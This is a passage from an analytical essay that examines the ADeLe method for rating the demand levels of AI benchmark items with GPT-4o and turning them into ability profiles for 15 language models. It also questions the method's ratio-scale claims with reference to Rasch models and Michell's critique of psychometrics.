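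Romero and colleagues express the rule as a formula, level = log(√B/p), where p is the share of people who succeed and the logarithm has base B. With a base of 10, an item that 10% of people solve is at level 1.5, and one that 1% solve is at level 2.5. Their own version drops the square root, which lowers every level by 0.5. It also defines "people" as the world's population, whose success rate they estimate by prompting a language model.

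The tenfold rule is a design choice intended to keep the steps consistent within and across scales. It does not by itself settle whether the result is a ratio scale.

### How a language model assigns the levels

Human raters in the study needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so rating all 16,108 items on all 18 scales by hand would have taken about 2,900 to 5,800 hours. Zhou and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to produce the 289,944 ratings. Each prompt contained one item, the full rubric for one scale, and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. The researchers used one fixed version of the model, released in May 2024, and set its temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero.

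To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three of the five rating each item independently. They then met to set a final level using the Delphi method, a procedure for reaching consensus among experts. If an item's highest and lowest ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they took the majority rating.

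The study measures agreement with an index called r_WG. It compares how much the ratings of an item vary with how much they would vary if the raters chose levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

Exact agreement gives 1, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Before the human raters met, their agreement averaged 0.83 across the 18 scales, from 0.70 for social sciences and humanities to 0.91 for three scales, including comprehension. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and for expression.

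These figures allow for more disagreement than they seem to. Random ratings on six levels have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so raters who differed by one level on every item would still have an index of 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83. An average of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o and the consensus differed by one level on four items out of five, or that they agreed on four and differed by two levels on the fifth. Zhou and colleagues found that most pairs of ratings were equal or close together, but under the tenfold rule, even a one-level difference changes the number of people who could solve the item by a factor of ten.

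Random errors of this size distort the profile of a single item more than the estimate of a system's ability, which draws on hundreds or thousands of items. A consistent tendency to rate too high or too low would not average out in the same way.

### Why raters disagreed

The human raters traced their disagreements to several causes. Some who did not use English daily had misread a word or a technical term. Some items were beyond the raters' own knowledge, and cultural background affected ratings, especially on the knowledge scales. In a few cases, a rater could not explain their rating afterwards, possibly because they had been tired.

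At least one of GPT-4o's largest differences from the human consensus may have been about the kind of knowledge an item needs rather than its difficulty. The item asks what results from fertilisation and offers ten lists of biological processes. The human consensus on knowledge of applied sciences was 0, while GPT-4o gave it 4. The humans may have classed the question as natural science, which has its own scale. If so, a finer description of each level would not have resolved the disagreement.

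Zhou and colleagues also looked for gaps of two levels or more between GPT-4o's rating and the human rating on the scale where an item makes its highest demand. In every case they found, GPT-4o's rating was higher. GPT-4o may overrate demands, but the way these cases were selected would produce much the same pattern even if it didn't. The humans rated each sampled item on only one scale, so GPT-4o's ratings had to determine which scale was the highest, and a scale that GPT-4o underrated was less likely to qualify.

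Agreement between raters does not guarantee that a level is right. One item describes a celebrity who will suffer from gossip whether or not she denies it, and asks which of four statements must be true. GPT-4o and the human consensus both rated it level 5 for mind modelling, so by the tenfold rule about one person in 10,000 could solve it. Yet it reads like an ordinary verbal reasoning exam question, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. The researchers concede that in such cases either both raters are wrong or the scales have missed something.

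### Other models and reshuffled answers

If the rubrics fix the scale, another competent rater should assign much the same levels. The supplement to the *Nature* paper tests this with two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.83, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.86. The supplement reports an average of 0.74 for LLaMA, though its 18 separate figures for that model average 0.77. Both models did worst on knowledge of formal sciences, where DeepSeek-V3's agreement was 0.67 and LLaMA's was 0.54, both below the usual threshold for good agreement.

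The researchers also compared how well the three sets of ratings predicted success. They trained an assessor, a separate model that uses an item's demand levels and unguessability to predict whether a particular AI system will solve it. They measured accuracy as the chance that the assessor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On items similar to those it had trained on, the assessor scored 0.838 with GPT-4o's ratings, 0.835 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.803 with LLaMA's. A single rating of general difficulty, which GPT-4o gave without a rubric, scored only 0.729. The detailed ratings evidently contain information that a general impression of difficulty lacks.

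This is good evidence that the ratings are useful, but weaker evidence that different raters produce the same scale. The assessor was a random forest, which predicts by applying a series of tests, such as whether a level is above 3. If DeepSeek-V3 had rated every item one level higher than GPT-4o, a newly trained assessor would have tested whether the level was above 4 and predicted just as well, but every system's ability would have come out one level higher. Directly comparing the levels the models gave to the same items would be more informative than the similar prediction scores.

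In another test, the researchers changed the order of the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again. The order should hardly affect what a question demands, and average agreement with the original ratings was 0.92. For everyday knowledge, agreement was only 0.74, lower than it would have been if every rating had moved by one level. The test covers only one minor change, and rewording the rubrics or replacing their anchors would show more about how firmly the rubric text determines the levels.

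### How far the scale depends on its rater

All five human raters had co-written the study, which is an important limitation of the human check. They knew what the rubrics were supposed to mean, and the team had already revised the rubrics over several rounds of trials with human and AI raters. High agreement after such revisions shows that the text can guide people who helped develop it. Independent raters, with experts for the hardest items, would be a stronger test, especially since the authors admitted gaps in their own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues do not treat the human ratings as ground truth, and argue that good predictions are another reason to trust a rubric.

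GPT-4o, one of the fifteen systems under test, also had an unusually large influence on the study. Besides assigning the levels, it screened the original 21,996 items for wrong answer keys, subjective questions and ambiguity, and the researchers removed any item that received its lowest score on at least one of these checks. A person who reviewed 50 of the answer keys that GPT-4o had scored lowest for accuracy agreed with it on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not decide on the rest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then graded the test answers. The researchers dropped about another 12% of the items because the two graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's own answers.

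GPT-4o might misjudge the demands of the very items it cannot solve. The supplement reports an average correlation of −0.06 between its rating errors and its failures, which suggests no general link. The correlations for individual scales range from −0.35 to 0.38, so the average could hide effects in opposite directions, but with only 50 items per scale it is hard to tell a real effect from chance.

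Later researchers have treated the levels as independent of any particular rater. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which extends the approach from what AI systems can do to how they tend to behave, describes ADeLe's scales as absolute and the rater only as an "LLM-based annotator". That is reasonable only if it makes little difference which LLM does the rating, but it seems to matter at least in the formal sciences.

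The levels are fixed in the sense that adding a new AI system to the comparison does not change them, but replacing the language model that rates the items might. Zhou and colleagues see it as an advantage that ratings can improve as language models do, though any change in the levels would also change the systems' measured abilities. Researchers could keep old and new results comparable by having the new model rate all 16,108 items again and then recalculating every system's abilities from its existing answers. This would take another 289,944 ratings, without running the old systems again.

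## From demand levels to an ability score

To estimate a system's ability on one of the 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues run it on all 16,108 ADeLe items, sort the results by demand level and fit a curve to the success rates. The score depends on both the system and the researchers' choices, including which items they used.

### The items in the battery

Zhou and colleagues call their full set of items a battery, the usual term for a group of psychological tests. They searched the 2024 proceedings of six machine-learning and language-processing conferences for papers with "bench" in the title, then added some benchmarks from elsewhere. A benchmark qualified only if the leading models of the time, roughly at the level of GPT-4, scored below 75% on it. Its answers had to be objective and short enough for a language model to grade, and its multiple-choice questions needed at least four options.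 Benchmarks from nine publications met these criteria, with 63 tasks between them. The researchers drew up to 500 items at random from each task and discarded just over a quarter of the items in later quality checks. They also checked 100 of the automatic grades by hand and found 98 correct.

The task list on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence shows where the items came from:

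| Source | Content | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in 14 subject areas, from law to physics | 5,431 | 34% |
| TimeBench | Dates, durations and the order of events | 3,102 | 19% |
| AGIEval | University entrance and civil service exams | 1,931 | 12% |
| ChemLLMBench | Molecules and chemical reactions | 1,723 | 11% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | 1,664 | 10% |
| TruthQuest | Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars | 1,055 | 7% |
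| MedCalcBench | Medical calculations | 556 | 3% |
| SciBench | Scientific problems | 355 | 2% |
| LiveBench | Mathematics, reasoning, language, data analysis | 291 | 2% |

More than half the items come from two sources. Nearly a fifth are about time, which has no scale of its own, and few involve social understanding or spatial reasoning.

The 75% rule was meant to keep out trivial items, but it also favors benchmarks that are hard for reasons the demand levels don't record, such as confusing wording or an unusual answer format. Models might have scored 80% on a benchmark with the same levels and clearer questions, and the rule would have excluded it. For models like those of 2024, success rates in the battery are therefore probably somewhat lower than they would be on a random sample of items with the same levels. Nobody has measured how much lower. A system's ability is calculated without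 using other systems' results, but the results of GPT-4-level models helped determine which items are in the battery.

### Dominant slices

Most items make several demands at once, so a system that fails a physics question may not know the physics or may be unable to do the algebra. The cleanest remedy would be to use only items with a level above 0 on a single scale, but hardly any exist. Researchers could instead measure success for every combination of levels, but with six levels on each of 19 dimensions (the 18 scales and unguessability), that would take at least 6^19 items, or about 600 trillion.

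Zhou and colleagues use a compromise they call a dominant slice. For level 4 on the natural-science scale, for example, they keep the items that are at level 4 on that scale and no higher than 4 on any other. The medical question about the 58-year-old man is at level 5 for applied sciences and level 4 for natural sciences. It counts towards the applied-science curve but not the natural-science curve, because a system might fail it for lack of medical knowledge. If both levels were 5, it would count towards both curves, since the rule allows ties.

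On the natural-science scale, 3,785 of the 16,108 items remain: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. No scale has a slice at level 0, because no item in the battery is at level 0 on all 18 scales. Slices at level 1 are small or empty.

Each slice leaves out most of the battery, but every item appears in the slice for the scale on which its demand is highest. Ties are common, so many items appear in more than one slice. The item counts printed beside the curves for OpenAI's o1 add up to about 50,600, which means the average item contributes to about three curves. One failure can therefore lower three ability scores at once, so the 18 scores are less independent than they look.

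### Fitting the curve

For each level in the slice, the researchers calculate the percentage of items the system solved. They then fit a logistic curve to these success rates. This time the system stays the same and the demand level varies, so the curve falls from left to right.

Levels with at least 100 items all carry the same weight, and levels with fewer items carry proportionally less. On the natural-science scale, the 2,366 items at level 4 carry the same total weight as the 663 at level 3, while the 57 at level 2 carry less. Without this weighting, the level with the most items would largely determine the fit.

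Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial data point, or anchor, with a success rate of zero at level 20. It carries half the total weight. They consider total failure at level 20 plausible given what the levels mean. By the tenfold rule, only one person in 10^19 could solve an item at that level, and far fewer than 10^19 people have ever lived.

For many curves, the anchor makes almost no difference. A curve with ability 4.3 and steepness 1 already predicts only one success in 6.6 million attempts at level 20. The anchor matters more when success rates hardly fall over the levels in the battery, as with very strong systems that still solve many items at level 5. It also matters for spatial reasoning, the only scale on which success on the dominant items did not become less likely as the level rose. A curve fitted to such results can fall mainly because of the anchor. Zhou and colleagues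 attribute the poor fit for several models on this scale to having too few easy spatial items.

The final step is to read off the ability. On the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence defines it as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The papers use the area under the curve from level 0 onwards, which usually gives nearly the same number. If a system solved everything up to level 4.3 and nothing beyond it, the area would be a rectangle 4.3 levels wide and 1 high, or 4.3. A smooth curve loses some area to the left of the midpoint and gains about as much to the right. For a curve with midpoint m and steepness a, the exact area is

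ability = (1/a) × ln(1 + exp(a × m))

With a midpoint of 4.3, the area under the curve is 4.31 for a steepness of 1 and 4.52 for a steepness of 0.5. The midpoint and the area differ more for weak systems. If a system solves only 27% of items at level 0, a curve with a steepness of 1 crosses 50% at level −1, but the area under it is 0.31. The area can never be negative, which is one reason the researchers chose it.

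The curve makes no allowance for guessing. Suppose a system picks at random among four options on every item, and so succeeds 25% of the time at each level from 1 to 5. A logistic curve fitted to those five rates and the anchor has an area under it of between 2 and 3, depending on the fitting method, although the system has no ability. The effect in ADeLe should be smaller, because many of its questions have ten options or no options. Zhou and colleagues don't use their unguessability figures to correct the curve.

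### An example: Llama-3.1-405B on natural sciences

Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters, solved 62% of the 3,785 items in the natural-science slice. Zhou and colleagues estimate its ability at 4.3, the demand level at which it has an even chance of solving an item.

The researchers then imagine repeating each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times. The slice would contain 349,500 results at level 5 and 3,086 at all the other levels, so the average would drop to nearly the model's success rate at level 5, which is below 40%. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model had become much worse. Its ability would still be 4.3, because level 5 would still count as one level and the model's success rate there would be the same.

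This works because the copies are exactly as hard for the model as the originals. More generally, adding items leaves the ability score unchanged if, at each demand level, the system succeeds on the new items as often as on the old ones. This requires the demand level to capture everything that makes an item hard for the system, or the new items to resemble the old ones in whatever the level leaves out.

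Real additions could easily break this assumption. Suppose Llama solves 40% of the existing level-5 items, and someone adds another 699 level-5 items that also require level-5 logical reasoning, of which it solves 10%. Its success rate at level 5 would fall to 25%, which would lower its natural-science ability score even though it knew as much science as before and every item was correctly labeled. The method protects the score against changes in the number of items at each level, but not against changes in the kind of items.

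Zhou and colleagues tested the first kind of change with a smaller battery, ADeLe-Light. They treated an item as redundant if the ten items with the most similar demand profiles were very close to it, then deleted 90% of the redundant items at random. This left 6,179 items, and the ability profiles of the 15 models hardly changed. But the remaining items came from the same collection of tasks, so they were probably similar in kind to the deleted ones. Recalculating the abilities without MMLU-Pro, for example, would be a harder test.

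### How correlated demands affect a curve

The dominant slice isolates a demand less well at higher levels. At level 2, no other demand can be higher than 2, but at level 5 the others can be as high as 5. Higher-level items on the natural-science curve may therefore need more logic, more careful reading and more time as well as more science. If success falls, the curve doesn't show which of these is responsible.

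Suppose a system knows all of natural science but fails every item that requires logical reasoning above level 3. If half the natural-science items at level 4 also require level-4 logic, it will solve the other half, and its natural-science ability score will be about 4. On a battery with less demanding logic, the same system would get a higher natural-science score.

Zhou and colleagues describe ability as a property of the system that does not vary with the distribution of tasks. This is too strong, because they concede in the *Nature* supplement that dominant slices make the results depend on how the demands in the battery correlate, more so when items are less pure. The example of the repeated items supports a narrower claim, that a system's ability doesn't depend on how many items there are at each level.

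### Profiles of 15 models

The full set of 18 abilities is a system's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues produced profiles for 15 models in three families:

| Family | Share of all 16,108 items solved |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 10.2%, Davinci-002 15.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 41.4%, GPT-4o 71.3%, o1-mini 77.0%, o1 84.3% |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 1B 21.6%, 3B 37.8%, 11B 46.3%, 90B 64.5%, 405B 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B 35.3%, 7B 55.5%, 14B 69.8%, 32B 74.8% |

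The sizes are in billions of parameters. DeepSeek made the models in the third family by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. It trained several Qwen models on outputs from its R1 model. These distilled models and OpenAI's two o1 models are the reasoning models in the sample.

Model size mattered most on the knowledge scales, where the largest models had high abilities and small and distilled models had lower ones. Models trained to reason at length had higher abilities in logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and in social cognition. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. On the last two of these scales, non-reasoning models generally levelled off around level 4, while some reasoning models still had some success above level 5. Distillation into small models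 worked less well for spatial reasoning, which the researchers suggest may need both step-by-step reasoning and a large model.

The profiles therefore separate strengths that the overall scores combine. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model solved more items than Llama-3.1-405B, despite being less than a tenth of its size. Nobody could tell from the overall scores alone whether the smaller model knew more or reasoned better.

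In both the Llama and the distilled family, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second-largest on nearly every scale. This is weak evidence for a general law about size, because one family has only five models and the other only four, and the largest Llama model is version 3.1 while the other Llama models are version 3.2.

The comparison between reasoning models and the rest is also not controlled. The researchers asked the other models to reason step by step too, but limited their output to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. The higher limit could explain some of the difference. The sample also has no ordinary Qwen models to compare with the distilled ones. However, the researchers ran o1 at its "low" reasoning setting, so its profile may understate what it could do.

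The two oldest OpenAI models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, scored very low on every ability. They had not been trained to follow instructions and often repeated the question instead of answering it. A low score in, say, natural sciences may therefore reflect a failure to respond properly more than a lack of scientific knowledge.

Some scales also separate easy items from hard ones better than others. The curves for attention and for calibrating knowns and unknowns are steep and similar across models, and most cross 50% success between levels 3 and 4. The curves for knowledge of social sciences and humanities are flatter, so an item's level on that scale is a weaker predictor of whether a model will solve it.

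Much stronger models have appeared since o1, whose tested version dates from December 2024. In May 2026, the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still showed profiles for only the original 15 models. The *Nature* supplement analyses the demands of several benchmarks from 2025, but running newer models on the battery would be more useful. According to Zhou and colleagues, this takes a few hours on one graphics processor for a small model and hundreds or thousands of hours for a very large one. ADeLe-Light needs about a third as much computing.

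### How precise the scores are

The social cognition result is one of the more surprising ones, but it is based on some of the least data. Zhou and colleagues warn that it comes from only about 300 items. The counts beside the published curves are 53, 138, 139 and 13 items for levels 2 to 5. If a model solved half of the 13 hardest items, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about ±27 percentage points. With the 699 natural-science items at level 5, it would be only ±3.7 points. Verbal expression has even less data, with about 290 items, only one of them at level 5.

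The *Nature* supplement gives the average width of the 95% intervals across the 15 models for each scale at levels 2 to 5. The averages range from 1.3 to 17.4 percentage points, and most are below 6. The intervals seem too narrow for the number of items. For natural sciences at level 5, the average width is 2.4 points. With 699 items, an interval that narrow would require a success rate of about 3% or 97%, whereas a model that solves 40% of them should have an interval about 7 points wide. For social cognition at level 5, the average width is 17.4 points, but a model that solves half of the 13 items should have an interval about 54 points wide. The published intervals therefore seem to leave out much of the ordinary sampling error.

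These intervals describe success rates at single levels. Zhou and colleagues point out that they matter less than they seem to, because each ability comes from a curve fitted to all the levels together. Combining levels reduces the error, but the error still depends on the number of items. The natural-science slice has about 11 times as many items as the social-cognition slice, so if the curves have similar shapes, the sampling error of the natural-science ability should be about 3.3 times smaller. Neither sampling error would include errors in the demand levels or the effect of choosing different benchmarks, and running more models on the same battery would not reveal those problems.

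## Whether demand levels form a ratio scale

A system with an ability of 4.3 has twice the ability of a system at 2.15 only if demand levels form a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a non-arbitrary zero. If the levels form an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, the first system is 2.15 levels higher, but it is not meaningful to say it has twice the ability. If the levels only rank items, the size of the difference has no fixed meaning either.

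Zhou and colleagues argue for the strongest reading and say that they deliberately designed the scales as ratio scales. They argue that level 0 means an item makes no demand at all, and that the tenfold rule makes the steps equal both within each scale and across scales. They also argue that ratios between levels are meaningful, and "would like to say" that an item at level 6 doubles the demand of an item at level 3. They are more cautious in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, conceding that the choice of scale for a latent factor, such as an ability, is arbitrary and that the type of scale in IRT is controversial.

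### Where the zero lies

Psychologists can manage without a true zero because no human has zero capability. Developers, however, can give an AI system as much or as little computing as they like, so Zhou and colleagues take "no compute" as the scale's natural zero.

The rubrics use a different zero. Naming the capital of Japan is at level 0 for quantitative reasoning because it involves no quantities, although a language model must still compute the answer. This zero is reasonable, since whether a task involves any arithmetic is hardly a matter of convention, but it doesn't determine the distance to level 1. The step from no arithmetic to counting apples could be larger or smaller than the step from counting apples to calculating a discount.

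The volume scale lacks even that kind of zero. Its levels are proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Time has a true zero, but the zero point of its logarithm depends on the unit, because changing the unit adds a constant. If the level is the base-10 logarithm of the time in minutes, a 10-minute task is at level 1 and a 100-minute task is at level 2, a ratio of 2. If the time is in seconds, the same tasks are at levels 2.78 and 3.78, a ratio of 1.36.

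The tenfold rule has a similar problem because its two published versions give different success rates for the same level. At exactly level 2, the version based on one person in 10^(l−1) implies a rate of 10%, while the version based on groups of 10^l people implies about 3%. The difference matters a great deal for ratios but hardly at all for sorting items into whole-number levels, since 10% falls well inside the band for level 2.

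The table shows both versions applied to the same two items, along with the formulas Romero and colleagues use for the original scales (with a square root) and for their own (without it). In these formulas, p is the share of people who succeed.

| Rule for the level | Item that 10% of people solve | Item that 0.1% of people solve | Ratio of the levels | Success rate at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
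| One person in 10^(l−1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1,000% |
| 95% chance in a group of 10^l | 1.45 | 3.48 | 2.4 | 95% |
| log₁₀(√10/p) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 316% |
| −log₁₀(p) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The two items are exactly or almost exactly two levels apart under every rule, but the harder item's level is two to three times the easier one's, depending on the rule. Under two of the rules, more than 100% of people would have to succeed at level 0. Researchers have switched between these formulas without making the scale less useful, and by Stevens's test, a scale that stays useful when a constant is added to it is not a ratio scale.

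Rarity can be measured on a ratio scale. If p is the proportion of people who succeed, −log₁₀(p) is zero when everyone succeeds, and levels add when independent tasks are combined. If one person in 100 can do one task, and independently one in 100 can do another, then one in 10,000 can do both. Two tasks at level 2 therefore make an item at level 4, which is about as close as possible to adding lengths by laying rods end to end.

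However, an item's rarity depends on the population as well as the item. If better schooling doubled the share of people who can solve each hard item, each of those items would drop by 0.30 levels. Levels 2 and 4 would become 1.7 and 3.7, so the harder item's level would no longer be twice the easier item's. Rarity among people also doesn't show that the harder item demands twice as much of an AI system as the easier one.

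The zero of the ability scale is also a problem, because two definitions of ability diverge near zero, where agreement matters most for a ratio scale. If ability is the level at which a system's curve crosses 50%, two systems that cross at levels 1 and 0.5 differ by a factor of two. If ability is instead the area under the curve, as in the papers, and both curves have a steepness of 1, the same systems have abilities of 1.31 and 0.97, a ratio of 1.35.

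### Doubling the demand

Zhou and colleagues use log-odds to explain what a ratio of levels means. They argue that, because they fit logistic curves, doubling the level halves the log-odds of success and halving the level doubles them. The fitted curves do not behave this way, although Romero and colleagues repeat the claim as a design feature of the rubrics.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so its log-odds of success at demand level d are a(4.3 − d), where a is the steepness. Doubling the level from 3 to 6 changes the log-odds from 1.3a to −1.7a, whereas halving them would give 0.65a. With a steepness of 1, the model's chance of success falls from 79% to 15%, but halving the log-odds would only lower it to 66%. On this curve, doubling the level halves the log-odds only from level 1.43 to level 2.87.

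The claim would fail with other numbers too, because halving the log-odds never changes their sign. A system that usually succeeds at level 3 would still usually succeed at levels 6, 12 and 24, with its chance of success approaching 50% from above. For a system that usually fails, doubling the level would make the item easier, because log-odds of −2 (a 12% chance of success) would become −1 (a 27% chance). A curve that followed this rule would never cross 50%, so the system would have no ability as the paper defines it.

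### Odds instead of log-odds

Zhou and colleagues cite Freund's *Rasch and Rationality* for the claim, a doctoral dissertation that deals with the odds and log-odds forms of the Rasch model separately. Zhou and colleagues may have confused the two forms, because a very similar claim about odds is correct.

In the Rasch model with a steepness of 1, the log-odds equal ability minus difficulty. Raising e to the power of each side gives

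odds = exp(ability) / exp(difficulty) = A / D

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch himself used a multiplicative form, in which the odds of success are a number for the person times a number for the item. *Probability Time Trials*, a note on ways to write the model, gives the equivalent formula for the chance of success, which in the present notation is A/(A + D). The odds are therefore A/D, so doubling A doubles the odds on every item, and doubling D halves them. A system with A = 8 has odds of 4, or an 80% chance, on an item with D = 2. Its odds fall to 2 (a 67% chance) at D = 4 and to 1 (a 50% chance) at D = 8.

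The ratio of two systems' odds of success is the same on every item, but the ratio of their log-odds changes with the item's difficulty. Suppose the systems' abilities are 4 and 3 before exponentiation. On an item of difficulty 2, their log-odds are 2 and 1, a ratio of 2. On an item of difficulty 1, their log-odds are 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio of their odds is 2.72 on both items.

A and D are therefore the quantities on the ratio scale, and the demand level is at best the logarithm of D. With a steepness of 1, each extra level multiplies D by 2.72, so an item at level 6 is 20 times as difficult as an item at level 3, and doubling the difficulty takes 0.69 of a level. By the same calculation, a system with an ability level of 4.3 is 8.6 times as able as one with an ability level of 2.15.

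This repair works only if all systems have the same steepness, and in ADeLe they do not. For a system with a steepness of 0.5, going from level 3 to level 6 divides the odds by 4.5 instead of 20, so "twice as difficult" has no single meaning. Freund similarly argues that attributes that behave as the Rasch model predicts have a ratio scale, while those that follow the two-parameter model, in which steepness varies between items, have only an interval scale. In ADeLe the steepness varies between systems rather than items, but in both cases doubling the difficulty has no uniform effect on the odds. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses a hypothetical IRT capability score as its example of an interval scale.

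Even the Rasch model's claim to a ratio scale is open to dispute. In *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, van der Linden (1993) notes that one way of writing the model seems to have a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero, while another seems to have a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, yet both fit the data equally well. One can also stretch the ability scale in some places and squeeze it in others without changing anyone's chance of success on any item, as long as the item curves change to match. He concludes that a good fit supports only an ordinal scale.

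### Whole-number ratings

This argument applies less to ADeLe than to ordinary IRT, because ADeLe assigns an item's level using written descriptions rather than a statistical fit. But the rater only chooses among six descriptions, and could choose the same ones if they were labeled 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Much of the evidence for the ratings would still hold. The random-forest assessor relies on thresholds, so its predictions would be practically the same with the new labels. Its accuracy shows that the order of the levels is informative, but not that the steps between them are equal.

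A better test would use a model whose predictions depend on the spacing between levels, such as a logistic regression, which multiplies each level by a weight and adds the results. If evenly spaced labels predicted success on new items across many systems clearly better than other spacings did, that would be evidence that the levels are equal steps in log-odds.

Zhou and colleagues defend their use of whole numbers by noting that researchers usually treat ordinal ratings as interval or ratio data when there are at least five levels. The article they cite for this compares methods of statistical estimation. Treating ratings as ordinary numbers may have little effect on such estimates, but it doesn't give the scale a true zero. Rounding also makes the ratios uncertain. Under the group version of the tenfold rule, a rating of 4 covers exact levels from 3 to 4, and a rating of 2 covers exact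 levels from 1 to 2, so the true ratio between two such items could be anything from 1.5 to 4. For items rated 5+, the ratio has no upper limit.

The researchers also say they consider the scales ratio scales because they interpret the magnitudes as more than ranks. That describes how they use the numbers, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether this choice of interpretation can determine a scale's type.

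### Michell's objection

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses psychologists of assuming that abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. He particularly objects to their habit of deciding a scale's type by stipulating which transformations of the numbers are allowed. In his view, the type depends on the structure of the attribute itself, and that structure may be only an ordering.

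Levels form an order if people can rank them consistently. To form a quantity, they must also be additive, which means that when one level is greater than another, some third level makes up exactly the difference, as a 30-centimetre rod makes up the difference between 70 centimetres and a metre. Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one item is harder than another, but according to Michell, none can explain what would make an item require exactly double the ability.

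The ADeLe paper considers calibrating some scales with generated items, such as reasoning problems with more and more components. "Twice the demand" could then have meant twice as many components. The paper rejects this approach because each scale would have had its own unit, and nobody could have compared ten steps of deduction with a history question. This makes the scales more comparable in principle, but leaves them without a unit that has a concrete meaning.

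Michell discusses two replies from defenders of IRT. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that researchers test whether an ability is quantitative every time they check that an IRT model fits their data. Michell answers that test builders usually discard the items that fit badly, and that with enough effort they could find items to fit any model. Embretson concedes that psychological traits have no natural metric, but defends the Rasch model because equal intervals on its scale have the same meaning for the log-likelihood of solving items. Michell thinks this usefulness is no evidence that the trait is a quantity. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, reports a practical worry from Sijtsma, that taking the objection seriously could slow psychological research substantially.

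Embretson's reply seems the most useful one for AI evaluation. A company deciding whether to use a system needs to know how likely the system is to succeed, but doesn't need to know whether logical ability is really a quantity. However, the reply justifies only statements about differences in log-odds, so it doesn't support the claim that one system has twice the ability of another.

Of Michell's arguments, the most awkward for IRT is that removing error from a test would make its measurements less precise, which is odd because removing error improves the experiment. If researchers could remove every source of chance, each person would solve all the items up to some difficulty and none above it. The results would rank the people and the items but not show the distances between them, because IRT infers distances from the gradual slope of the curve relating ability to the probability of success.

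In ADeLe, the slope probably depends largely on how much items at the same level differ. A finer rubric would reduce these differences and make the curves steeper. Each level would then multiply D by a larger factor, even though the systems and items had not changed. The levels themselves would remain, since they come from the rubrics. This argument therefore weakens ADeLe less than IRT, but only if the rubrics space the levels properly.

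Michell proposes testing whether an attribute is quantitative with conditions from the theory of conjoint measurement. One of them, double cancellation, applies to three systems, A, B and C. Suppose A does at least as well at level 3 as B does at level 2, and B does at least as well at level 4 as C does at level 3. If success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, then A must do at least as well at level 4 as C does at level 2. If A does worse, the model is wrong however the levels are spaced.

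Researchers could try this on the success rates of ADeLe's 15 systems. They would probably find violations, because the systems' curves differ in steepness. Curves that cross already violate the simpler condition that the systems rank in the same order at every demand level.

### Calibration on human test results

Romero and colleagues compared demand levels with people's success rates to test whether the steps between levels are equal, both within each scale and across scales. They applied the ADeLe rubrics to text-only items from five public sources.

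| Source | Who took the test | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international school assessment | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in mathematics, reading and science |
| TIMSS, an international school assessment | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 | 300 in mathematics and science |
| ICAR, a free set of cognitive tests | Nearly 97,000 people in the original sample, about three quarters of them in the United States | 25 in reasoning |
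| UK Biobank, a British health study | 168,415 adults, recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 in reasoning, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of language models' reliability | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 in five areas |

None of these groups resembles the world population, so the researchers asked language models to adjust the results. Each prompt described the test and the people who took it, gave an item and the group's success rate on it, and asked what percentage of people worldwide would succeed. The model had to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other differences. In one PISA item, for example, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The researchers used five language models and up to 27 wordings of each prompt.

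Nobody knows the true success rates for the whole world, so the researchers checked a smaller extrapolation. They gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked them to predict the results of the full sample. On ICAR, the models' average errors ranged from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, lower than the 6.8 points from assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup. On PISA, the models' errors ranged from 8.7 to 11.2 points.

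On TIMSS the adjustment helped little, if at all. The models' errors were between 12.1 and 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the unadjusted subgroup results. Their predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, while the unadjusted results correlated at 0.83. The adjusted and unadjusted figures may not cover exactly the same countries and items, but they give little reason to trust the models with very different populations.

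To calibrate the scales, the researchers used dominant slices, as in ADeLe. For each scale, they averaged the estimated world difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the tenfold rule were right, the line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope of m means that the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of B = 10^m per level, where B is the base.

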